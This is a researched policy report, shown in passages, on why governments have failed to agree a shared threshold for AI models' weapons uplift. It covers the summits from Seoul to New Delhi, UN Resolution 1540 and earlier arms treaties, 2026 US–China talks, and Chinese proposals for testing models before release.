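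The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and his colleagues Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed. The Western signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Xue has advised the Chinese government on AI governance, but none of the signatories could make commitments on behalf of a state.

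Their line is broader than the ministers' because "actors" can include governments and weapons of mass destruction include nuclear ones. It is also narrower, because the first part of the sentence covers only the design of a weapon, while the Seoul statement extends to production, acquisition and use, the stages where Aum Shinrikyo struggled. "Substantially" is as vague as "meaningfully". Two people could both sign the sentence with one meaning a 20% improvement and the other a tenfold one.

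The scientists seem to have recognised this problem. At a meeting in Venice that September, they called on developers to make a high-confidence case for safety before deploying a model whose capabilities exceed set thresholds. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for specific, verifiable red lines and for an international body to standardise evaluations. They did not propose a figure themselves.

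### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit in February 2025 was supposed to receive the threshold proposals. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to include jobs, investment and the environment. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The final statement set no thresholds. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

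India moved the focus further towards development at its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including all three main powers, endorsed a declaration that was largely about access, skills and economic benefits. Companies made new voluntary commitments, but these concerned testing in more languages and data on how people use AI.

| Summit | China signed | US signed | UK signed | Plan for shared thresholds |
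|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The only statements that all three governments signed contained no plan for thresholds. Four summits are too few to prove that China stayed out of the Seoul statement because of the plan, and each government had other reasons for its choices.

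The scientific part of the Seoul plan did better. Ministers had asked for more shared reports on the evidence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* continues that work. Its many experts include a contributor from Concordia AI.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. The panel has 40 members serving in a personal capacity, including two from China, two from the United States and one from Britain. The United States voted against their appointment.

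In July 2026, the panel published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It found that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded their risk thresholds, but still defined those thresholds themselves, "without standardized evaluation or external verification". That finding also fairly describes what had come of the pledge ministers made in Seoul more than two years earlier.

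The panel also warned that advanced models might help private actors with biological threats, but it said little about how to measure the danger. Its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so it could assess the evidence for a pass line but not recommend one.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva a few days later. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that representatives of 170 countries attended. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Xinhua, 2026) reports general calls for cooperation and for putting principles into practice, but does not mention thresholds. A second session will follow in New York in 2027.

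The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most of the other groups put safety first. The governments' choice is understandable, since most countries have no frontier developer to regulate and worry more about being left behind. But it makes the Dialogue an unlikely place to negotiate a test of whether AI models aid weapons development.

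Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She has also argued that smaller groups of countries can act before a global framework exists.

### Why a number was harder than words

In May 2024, there was no accepted way to measure "meaningful" help. Ministers gave themselves less than nine months to develop proposals, but the 2025 laboratory trial alone took more than a year and was inconclusive. Even a government eager to set a number would have struggled to defend one by the Paris summit.

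With a numerical limit, governments can also see whose models fail. The original statement referred to "meaningful" assistance, which let every government assume that its own companies would pass. Suppose the governments had instead agreed on a maximum uplift ratio of 2.5 for written attack plans. Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 in May 2025, so an American company would have had to withhold a major product or dispute a difference far too small for such a trial to establish.

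Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put chemical and biological weapons among its priorities. The American institute became CAISI that June and also took on more national security work. This shift from safety to security may have improved the testing of weapons risks, but it also gave governments more reason to keep the results to themselves, which makes it harder to agree on a shared threshold because both sides need to see the results.

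The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* reports that Xi Jinping warned in July 2026 against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which the newspaper interprets as a rebuke of American policy. China's draft export bans also cite national security. Each government can present its own controls as protection and its rival's as an attempt to hold it back, and either could see a weapons threshold as another such attempt.

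### Whose forum?

In July 2026, China launched the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an alternative to the Western-led summits. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, and others joined later. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports 38 by November.

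No member of the G7 or the EU has joined China's organisation. Of the countries that signed the Seoul statement, only Indonesia and Kenya appear on SESEC's list. The organisation therefore includes almost none of the states that planned to develop a threshold.

WAICO's first priority is capacity-building, followed by industrial cooperation and support for the UN. Its founding agreement mentions reducing risks, and its council can set up working groups, so it could eventually create one on testing. Its early business has been on other topics. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iranian officials at the first summit called for affordable access to models and computing power and criticised technology restrictions.

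The argument over forums is partly about who deserves a say. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed WAICO and said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The United Nations panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. An attack would affect them too, and many rely on open-weight models that a strict threshold might make unavailable. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, rejected global governance of AI altogether.

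For a release test, however, the United States and China matter far more than other countries. By the panel's figures, American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025, and the two countries hold about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. A threshold that both enforced would cover most dangerous models even if no other country signed. Without them, even a threshold endorsed by 170 countries would cover very few. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold their own AI dialogue, independent of the UN and WAICO.

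## UN Resolution 1540 and earlier weapons treaties between rivals

In April 2004, China, Russia, Britain and the United States all voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which binds every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. Ministers returned to the danger of such groups acquiring these weapons in Seoul 20 years later. The resolution does not mention AI, but it shows what rivals have been willing to promise each other on this subject and how well they have kept such promises.

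### Why rivals voted for Resolution 1540

The attacks of September 2001 made governments fear that terrorists would use weapons of mass destruction if they could get them. Investigators then exposed the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. His network relied on private firms and middlemen in several countries, while the existing treaties mainly bound states. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that the resolution was meant to address such gaps.

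President George W. Bush proposed the resolution in September 2003, and the Council's five permanent members negotiated a draft among themselves for months before showing it to the other members. All 15 members voted for it, including Pakistan, which held an elected seat. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every UN member, so no country had to sign or ratify anything. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) pointed out that this was quicker than making a treaty, but that success would depend on getting states to carry out the resolution.

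The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) contains three main duties:

- States must not support non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use these weapons.
- States must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do so, or to assist or finance anyone who does.
- States must control "related materials", by keeping them secure, policing borders and regulating exports.

The permanent members could accept the resolution because none had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, and each already had an interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The text also leaves the details to national governments. It requires laws to be "appropriate" and "effective", terms as open to interpretation as "meaningfully" in the Seoul statement.

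### What states have done about it

By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had filed a first report on their controls, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing on the Security Council's work. The other eight members were more than 21 years late, since the resolution asked for these reports within six months of its adoption.

A government can file a report without having effective controls. The resolution requires every state to regulate exports of related materials. By early 2026, only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had passed export control laws, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Costa Rica was still developing its national plan in April 2026.

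The resolution sets no penalty for failing to comply. All 15 Council members sit on the committee that oversees it, and a single objection can stop its experts from acting. In March 2026 the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts. The United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings, while Russia insisted that they work under the committee's strict direction. Jennifer MacNaughtan, a British diplomat, called the objections "unwarranted" in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* (2026).

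Still, the agreement has survived a sharp decline in relations between its sponsors. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council renewed the committee's mandate until November 2032. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the resolution plays a significant role in keeping these weapons from non-state actors. Rivals can apparently support such a rule for decades, as long as they don't have to agree on how strictly to apply it.

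### Could the resolution already cover an AI model?

Two of the duties in Resolution 1540 might apply to public AI models. The first requires states to outlaw assisting a non-state actor that seeks weapons of mass destruction. The resolution defines a non-state actor as any individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority, which includes an AI company. A company that knowingly gave terrorists a model trained for weapons work would surely be assisting them. But criminal law usually requires an accomplice to know or intend something about the crime, so a company that releases a model to millions of strangers, one of whom later misuses it, would probably not count as an accomplice.

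The duty to control related materials is more promising because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. The resolution defines them as "materials, equipment and technology" that meet two conditions:

1. They could be used to design, develop, produce or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or its means of delivery.
2. A relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement already covers them, or they are on a national control list.

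A model that gives substantial uplift would meet the first condition, but the second is the obstacle. Hyuk Kim's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article for the UN's crime and justice research institute, explains that AI alone is generally not a controlled item, but comes under control when someone combines it with a listed item. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports, defines controlled technology as information required to develop, produce or use a listed item. Software that detects faults in equipment for making controlled materials could therefore count as controlled technology, even if the same technique has ordinary uses.

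A lawyer could try to stretch this definition to cover a chatbot. If a model can supply the information needed to make a listed item, its weights arguably contain controlled technology. But export lists generally exempt information in the public domain, and models learn mostly from public text. A company that publishes a model's weights could also argue that the model itself is now public.

A government could avoid the argument by putting AI models on its national list. The United States announced such a rule in January 2025 but abandoned it before companies had to comply. It covered the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted open-weight models. China's draft export list would also cover some large models. Resolution 1540 does not make clear whether one country's list creates duties for others, so a single government could not settle the question for everyone.

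Listing models would not make them easy to control, either. Kim describes how the United States tried in 2020 to restrict software for analysing satellite and aerial images. Its criteria included a deep convolutional neural network, a technique so common that private companies, including ride-hailing services, thought the criterion merely described it. A rule that listed "large language models" would have the same problem. A useful list would have to identify the dangerous models, which would require the release test that governments have not agreed on.

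Kim also worries that the usual export checks stop working for software. A licensing officer normally considers the item, its destination, its stated use and the buyer. But software can cross a border by email or through a cloud service, and a buyer can retrain it for another purpose, which leaves the buyer's identity as the best clue. In one study Kim cites, researchers adapted a daytime surveillance model to work at night using only infrared images, without the original training data.

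A company that hosts a model can check its customers, much as DHL told UN officials it screens shipments, customers and vendors, but nobody can check the identity of everyone who downloads an open-weight model. Kim also warns that judging buyers is political. Governments disagree about whom to distrust, except for well-known terrorist groups, and a refused licence may look like an attack on the buyer's country. A rule about non-state actors could therefore lead to another dispute between states.

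The scholars who have called for Resolution 1540 to address AI want to change it. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes expanding it to cover AI's role in developing and spreading weapons of mass destruction, including the misuse of generative AI. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that the resolution's language does not cover AI and that the UN should either update it or adopt a new resolution. Her study is mainly about autonomous drones and similar weapons, and she finds no comprehensive legal analysis of the resolution in relation to AI. Whether the existing text covers chatbots is therefore still fairly open, but the argument that it does looks weak.

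Diplomats have begun to link AI to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The UAE Mission to the UN told the Council that non-state actors could misuse AI to acquire these weapons, and asked governments and technology companies to develop safeguards together. In March 2026 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned that AI, gene editing and synthetic biology could aid proliferation, as Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reports. Neither country accepted a duty to control AI models in these statements.

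The Council could go further in its comprehensive review of the resolution, due by December 2027. China and the United States both have vetoes, so any binding change would need the consent of the two countries that matter most for AI. António Guterres has told the Council that countries need to agree on basic AI standards and methods of assessing risk, according to *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc*, a report by the Vietnamese news outlet An ninh Thủ đô. But the Council has struggled even to fill vacancies on its own expert group.

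### Three other agreements

Resolution 1540 was easy to accept because it left each state to write its own rules. Other agreements made different compromises.

| Agreement | Whom it restrains | Inspections | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Mainly states without nuclear weapons | Yes | Joined in 1992 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Every state that joins | None | Joined in 1984 |
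| Australia Group, 1985 | Exporters in member countries | None | Outside |
| Resolution 1540, 2004 | Non-state actors, through national laws | None | Voted for it |

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty while they were aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons in the following decade. Neither superpower wanted that, particularly if those countries included its rival's allies. They could agree because each expected to lose more from the spread of nuclear weapons than from a rule against it, and because the rule let them keep their own arsenals.

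Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of progress towards disarmament. The bargain was unequal, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. China at first condemned the treaty as a superpower monopoly, then joined 28 years after its first nuclear test. A state may refuse to accept a rule that appears designed to preserve a rival's lead until it has caught up.

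The same shared interest could exist for AI, since a pandemic started by a terrorist would threaten both China and the United States. But preventing the spread of a dangerous model has a commercial cost that preventing the spread of warheads did not, because American and Chinese companies compete to get their models to as many users as possible.

The **Biological Weapons Convention** bans an entire class of weapons for everyone, which avoids the inequality of the nuclear treaty, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

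Governments could agree in 1972 partly because the convention included no inspections that might catch them cheating. They later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would not detect cheating and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, describes an essay in which Xiao Xi of Jilin University criticises the convention's continuing lack of binding verification and warns that models with their safeguards removed could help bioterrorists.

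A government's promise to test its own companies' models in private would be hollow in the same way. Outsiders could at least retest an open-weight model, but for hosted models they would have to rely on the kind of assurance the Soviet Union gave.

After Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, 15 Western and allied countries formed the Australia Group in 1985 to compare their export rules. The group now has more than 40 members. It keeps common lists of chemicals, microbes and equipment, and members consult one another before approving a sale that another has refused. The lists are not legally binding, but they are specific enough for a customs officer to use. Members could agree on such specific lists because they already trusted one another and could add items without persuading their rivals.

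China has long objected to the group as a self-selected club that restricts other countries' trade, and in March 2026 Fu still spoke against the abuse of export controls "under the guise of national security", in Xinhua's paraphrase. Yet in 2002 China issued its own export rules for chemicals and biological agents, with lists that largely matched the group's. A common test for AI models might spread the same way, with Beijing writing similar questions into a Chinese standard without joining a Western body. That would be slower than a treaty and harder to confirm.

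### Is AI anything like a nuclear weapon?

Some strategists want to apply these older methods to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes limiting what "rogue actors" can do by controlling AI chips as governments control fissile material, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models. The comparison is strongest for chips, because few companies can make the most advanced ones, and most of those chips are in large data centres.

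In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that comparing AI to nuclear technology is a trap. One of the two errors they identify is assuming that because both technologies are disruptive, they are alike in other ways. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories, needs scarce materials such as uranium and plutonium, and has limited uses. AI develops largely through open collaboration and spreads into every part of the economy, so they find it closer to solar power in this respect.

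They also distinguish information asymmetry, in which a nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know who has it, from common ignorance, in which nobody can predict what dangers AI will create or where they will appear. Nuclear rivals could cooperate against proliferation because both understood the threat and the limits, whereas AI has no agreed limit.

Their second error is to treat the United States and China like the Cold War superpowers. The two economies depend on each other, their competition is not zero-sum, and many other countries and companies matter. Su and Jia think the comparison could push the two countries towards an arms race. They add that American hawks promote it to build domestic support for a tougher China policy. The comparison may also remind other countries of how the nuclear treaty restricted latecomers, giving them a reason to advance quickly before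 any AI rules take hold.

This argument is persuasive against governing all of AI like nuclear technology, but weaker against a release test for weapons uplift. The danger of uplift is known, and Chinese guidance, the Seoul statement and the scientists who met in Beijing all describe it in similar terms. Regulators don't know which models pose that danger, which is much closer to information asymmetry than to common ignorance.

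Their point about materials still holds despite this reply. Nobody can count the copies of a downloaded model the way an inspector can weigh uranium or count centrifuges. Controlling chips may slow the training of new models, but an existing model can run on far less hardware than it took to train. Any control that resembles the nuclear treaty would therefore have to apply before a model is released.

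Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, objects to another Cold War model, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. He was writing about an American proposal for the US and China to notify each other of serious AI incidents. He argues that a hotline suits weapons that a few states keep in known places under a chain of command, and that most AI risk does not fit that description. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. A dangerous flaw in one of them would quickly concern people far from Washington or Beijing.

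Yang prefers an early-warning system like those for disease. Under the International Health Regulations, a state that finds an unusual outbreak assesses whether the effects are serious, whether the event is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of its assessment. Governments agreed on this without choosing a number of deaths that makes an outbreak an emergency, so they might also be able to agree on rules for AI without agreeing on an uplift ratio.

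The health rules also have weaknesses. Governments strengthened them in 2005 after China had been slow to disclose SARS, but a state that expects to lose trade or prestige by reporting an outbreak still has a reason to delay. An AI company would have a similar reason to hide a dangerous result. Reporting also starts after something has gone wrong, which is too late for an open-weight model. A reporting rule would therefore work better as an addition to a release test than as a replacement for one.

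### China's white paper on AI and chemicals

China's government published a white paper on arms control on 27 November 2025. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the paper describes the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent" and appears to be the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight them. Earlier warnings, such as those in the AI Safety Governance Framework, came from a standards committee.

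The paper's sections on nuclear and biological weapons do not mention risks from AI. The omission of biology is odd, since most developers worry more about biological risks than chemical ones. The newsletter suggests that Beijing may have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that it had hosted jointly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It also notes that Chinese government bodies have mentioned biological and nuclear risks elsewhere, so the paper's single paragraph about chemicals does not show that Beijing has decided to ignore the other risks.

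The choice of partner organisation may matter more than the wording. The OPCW oversees the 1993 convention that bans chemical weapons, and China, Russia, Britain and the United States all belong to it. These rival governments already let its inspectors into private chemical plants as well as military sites. The OPCW has no mandate to test AI models, but China has chosen to discuss AI with it. The biological convention has no equivalent body, although President Trump and a senior State Department official both spoke in late 2025 in favour of using AI to verify compliance with it.

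## US–China talks on AI in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Both governments have confirmed in writing that they will hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for handling serious incidents. American officials have also spoken of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors and comparing how the two countries test models before release. China does not appear to have publicly confirmed either plan, and none of the reported official wording from the summits mentions biological weapons.

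### Beijing in May

Official talks on AI had stalled after a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, trace the talks' revival to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos on 7 April. The model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and Anthropic shared it only with selected organisations, none of them Chinese. Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

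Around the time of the Beijing summit in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would "set up a protocol" of best practices for AI to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these ...". Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, described the aim slightly differently, as keeping such actors from exploiting the models.

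The two versions would have different effects on open-weight models. An agreement aimed at preventing exploitation would still let developers publish models shown to be unable to help with weapons. If the aim is instead to keep non-state actors from obtaining powerful models, nobody could publish the weights of such a model, as most Chinese developers do with theirs. Bessent was speaking in an interview and may not have chosen his words with this distinction in mind.

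Neither government seems to have published a protocol. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but not AI. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. The dialogue therefore had support from both sides, but the claim of a protocol rested on Bessent's account.

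### Washington in September

Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September to prepare for Xi's state visit. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of national security incidents involving AI. Bessent also wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed that the teams had discussed AI.

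The summit produced the year's firmest commitments. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House released a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In the fact sheet, the White House also promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's Foreign Ministry issued its own one-page statement, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced the channel.

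Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to disclose. This matters for cases like those in Anthropic's misuse report that month. The company had banned researchers for work that could aid weapons development, though no attack had taken place. The published terms do not settle whether Washington would have told Beijing if one of those researchers had been in China.

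Trump also limited what the dialogue could achieve. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, because America was at least a year ahead. British and American tests of public models suggest a shorter lead of roughly four to seven months over the best Chinese open-weight models in several areas. Either way, a government that wants to protect its lead will be reluctant to let a rival examine its best models.

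### Shenzhen in November

Bessent came closest to describing a release test in a New York speech on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) gives nearly the same wording from his prepared remarks.

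Exchanging best practices falls far short of agreeing on a test. American officials could explain how they draw out a model's full ability, and Chinese officials could explain their question banks, without either side changing what it allows companies to release. Still, Bessent had moved from keeping models out of the wrong hands to checking them before release, which is more useful for models that anyone can download.

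Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told leaders at the summit the same day that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

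A day later, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. He may object to global rules but accept a bilateral arrangement, so the remark does not necessarily contradict his speech. It is too vague to show that he had a release test in mind.

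Bessent also described an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that they agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. That commitment covers the weapons themselves but not AI models that might help someone make them.

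| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol on non-state actors, May | Bessent's public remarks | No confirmation found |
| Dialogue on AI risks, May and September | White House fact sheet in September | Foreign Ministry, in May and September |
| Channel for AI incidents, September | White House fact sheet | Foreign Ministry statement |
| Exchange on testing before release, November | Bessent's speech | No confirmation found |
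| Human control, November | Bessent, about military decisions | Xi, about AI in general |
| "Joint guardrails", November | Trump's press conference | No confirmation found |

Progress on trade has been easier to see. The leaders created a Board of Trade in May, it began work in late September, and its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a session of the AI dialogue after Shenzhen or a text setting out the guardrails. Officials may have met privately, or they may count the summit as the November meeting.

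### Unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua

American and Chinese researchers had discussed the same problems for years. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Diplomats call this a Track II dialogue because participants can explore ideas without committing their governments.

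In February 2026 the two institutions met in Munich and discussed how non-state actors might misuse AI. Participants published essays on the subject in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* and CISS's Chinese collection *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), both of which appeared before Bessent mentioned his protocol. The overlap between the essays and the protocol suggests that the ideas were already familiar to people who follow the official talks, but it does not prove that officials took them from the essays. CISS does research for China's Foreign Ministry and other ministries, so it has a way to reach Chinese officials.

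Kyle Chan, writing for the American side, proposes three forms of cooperation:

- **Common guidelines for releasing models.** These would include limits on what models may tell users about cyber, chemical and biological attacks.
- **Sharing information about misuse.** Governments and companies would exchange examples of prompts, patterns of behaviour and, where possible, the identities of those involved.
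- **An emergency channel.** If a terrorist group disguised an attack to look like the other country's work, officials could quickly clear up the confusion.

The first proposal is meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the least restricted model in either country. But shared limits on a model's answers would mostly help with hosted models, so the two countries would also need to agree on which open-weight models developers may publish.

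Chan says AI can help unsophisticated groups develop biological or chemical weapons "at an expert level". The 2025 laboratory trial does not support this claim for novices, although newer models might help them more. The case for cooperation doesn't depend on the claim, because the two governments could agree to measure the danger while disagreeing about how large it is now.

His colleague Michael O'Hanlon supports the proposals but doubts they will be enough. Biological laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear sites because they lack a large, distinctive physical presence. He suggests screening people who want to use advanced DNA-synthesis tools, but expects such measures to work only if the major powers stop using advanced technologies against one another. On that view, a release test would have to wait until relations among those powers are much better.

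Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks the US and China could start with narrow, practical steps, such as separately adopting safeguards against dangerous chemical and biological answers from AI models, and holding limited exchanges between regulators. Each successful step would build the working-level trust needed for the next. He also wants the measures to leave room for economic development and opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities.

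According to Qi, an AI tool for biological design is most dangerous when laboratories are poorly supervised, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how is available online. This fits the evidence that an attacker needs more than information. A release test would therefore work best alongside controls on laboratories and materials, which the two governments could strengthen even if they never agreed on the standard a model must meet to pass.

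Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, argues that cooperation between the two countries is necessary but not sufficient, because attackers could use models from elsewhere. He wants the two countries to agree on a minimum set of safety standards and red lines, then take them to the United Nations. He considers this subject easier than most because the aim is to restrict dangerous users, not to hold back either country's AI industry.

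### Who counts as a non-state actor?

The essays also differ in whom they mean by "non-state actors". Chan is concerned with terrorists, criminal organisations and other malicious groups. Li Qiang of the China University of Political Science and Law uses the term in the broadest sense, to include companies, universities, non-governmental organisations and loose groups of hackers. His list of threats to national security includes the use of AI to split the country or influence government decisions, as well as terrorist attacks.

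American companies could be asked to help suppress political activity that is legal in the United States if a protocol covered everything on Li's list. Chan's plan to share the identities of suspected users would be especially hard to accept, because Beijing might treat a separatist as a security threat when Washington considered that person only a dissident. Limiting the protocol to attempts to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction would avoid much of this problem. Resolution 1540 already requires both countries to stop non-state actors from making or obtaining these weapons.

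### Chinese proposals for testing before release

The most detailed proposals for a release test come from the Chinese collection. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, argues that the usual debate over open versus closed models is too simple. She would ask which of a model's capabilities are safe to release publicly and which need extra control. In her view, a developer could openly release general reasoning or programming help, but should restrict a model with proven abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

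Her proposal would work roughly as follows:

1. Before publishing a model's weights, the company assesses how people might misuse it.
2. It tests what users without specialist training could do with the model, and invites outside experts, for example in biosecurity.
3. It widens access in stages, from researchers to a limited group and then to the public.
4. It delays the weights if the safety research is not yet mature.

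This comes close to what independent Western evaluators recommend for open-weight models, and it goes further than current Chinese law, which doesn't require developers to measure weapons uplift. Xiao doesn't say how strong an ability must be to trigger restrictions, or whether testers should first remove the model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot hold back some of the model's abilities. It would have to remove a dangerous ability before release, perhaps by filtering the training data, or publish a different model. Staged access gives testers more time, but only until the weights are released. Xiao recognises that developers cannot fully control open models, so she adds downstream measures, such as monitoring by cloud companies and online platforms.

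Lu Chuanying of Tongji University proposes that countries test frontier models together, share their research and recognise one another's evaluation standards. Mutual recognition usually means that a product approved in one country does not have to repeat the same test in another. This would save developers time and could make a common standard more attractive to them.

Accepting each other's test results could also make the system only as strong as its weaker tester. Suppose one country's laboratory misses 5% of dangerous models and the other's misses 20%. A dangerous model from the second country would then have a 20% chance of passing. If both laboratories tested every model and their errors were independent, they would both miss only 1% of dangerous models (0.05 × 0.20). In practice the errors would overlap, because both laboratories might miss the same trick for drawing out a model's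 abilities, but a second test would still catch some mistakes.

Lu also wants a binding convention with minimum standards for reviewing the safety of open-source models. He would base it on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and include regular assessments and a fund to help countries comply. The comparison is imperfect because a factory can replace one chemical with another, but a developer may have no equally useful substitute for publishing a model's weights. The fund is still sensible because many countries cannot afford their own specialist testers.

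Two other contributors support restrictions on the most dangerous models. Li says developers should limit the deployment of high-risk models. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, wants to extend multilateral export controls to highly capable models and make companies responsible for supervising the open-source models they release. He also wants cloud providers to check who is using their computers to train large models.

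Sun is willing to borrow from American policy, although he thinks US controls mainly serve to win the technology race. He thinks they can also keep unidentified users away from powerful models. But one of his examples is the export rule that the US government announced in January 2025 and then abandoned, so it is not evidence of whether such controls work.

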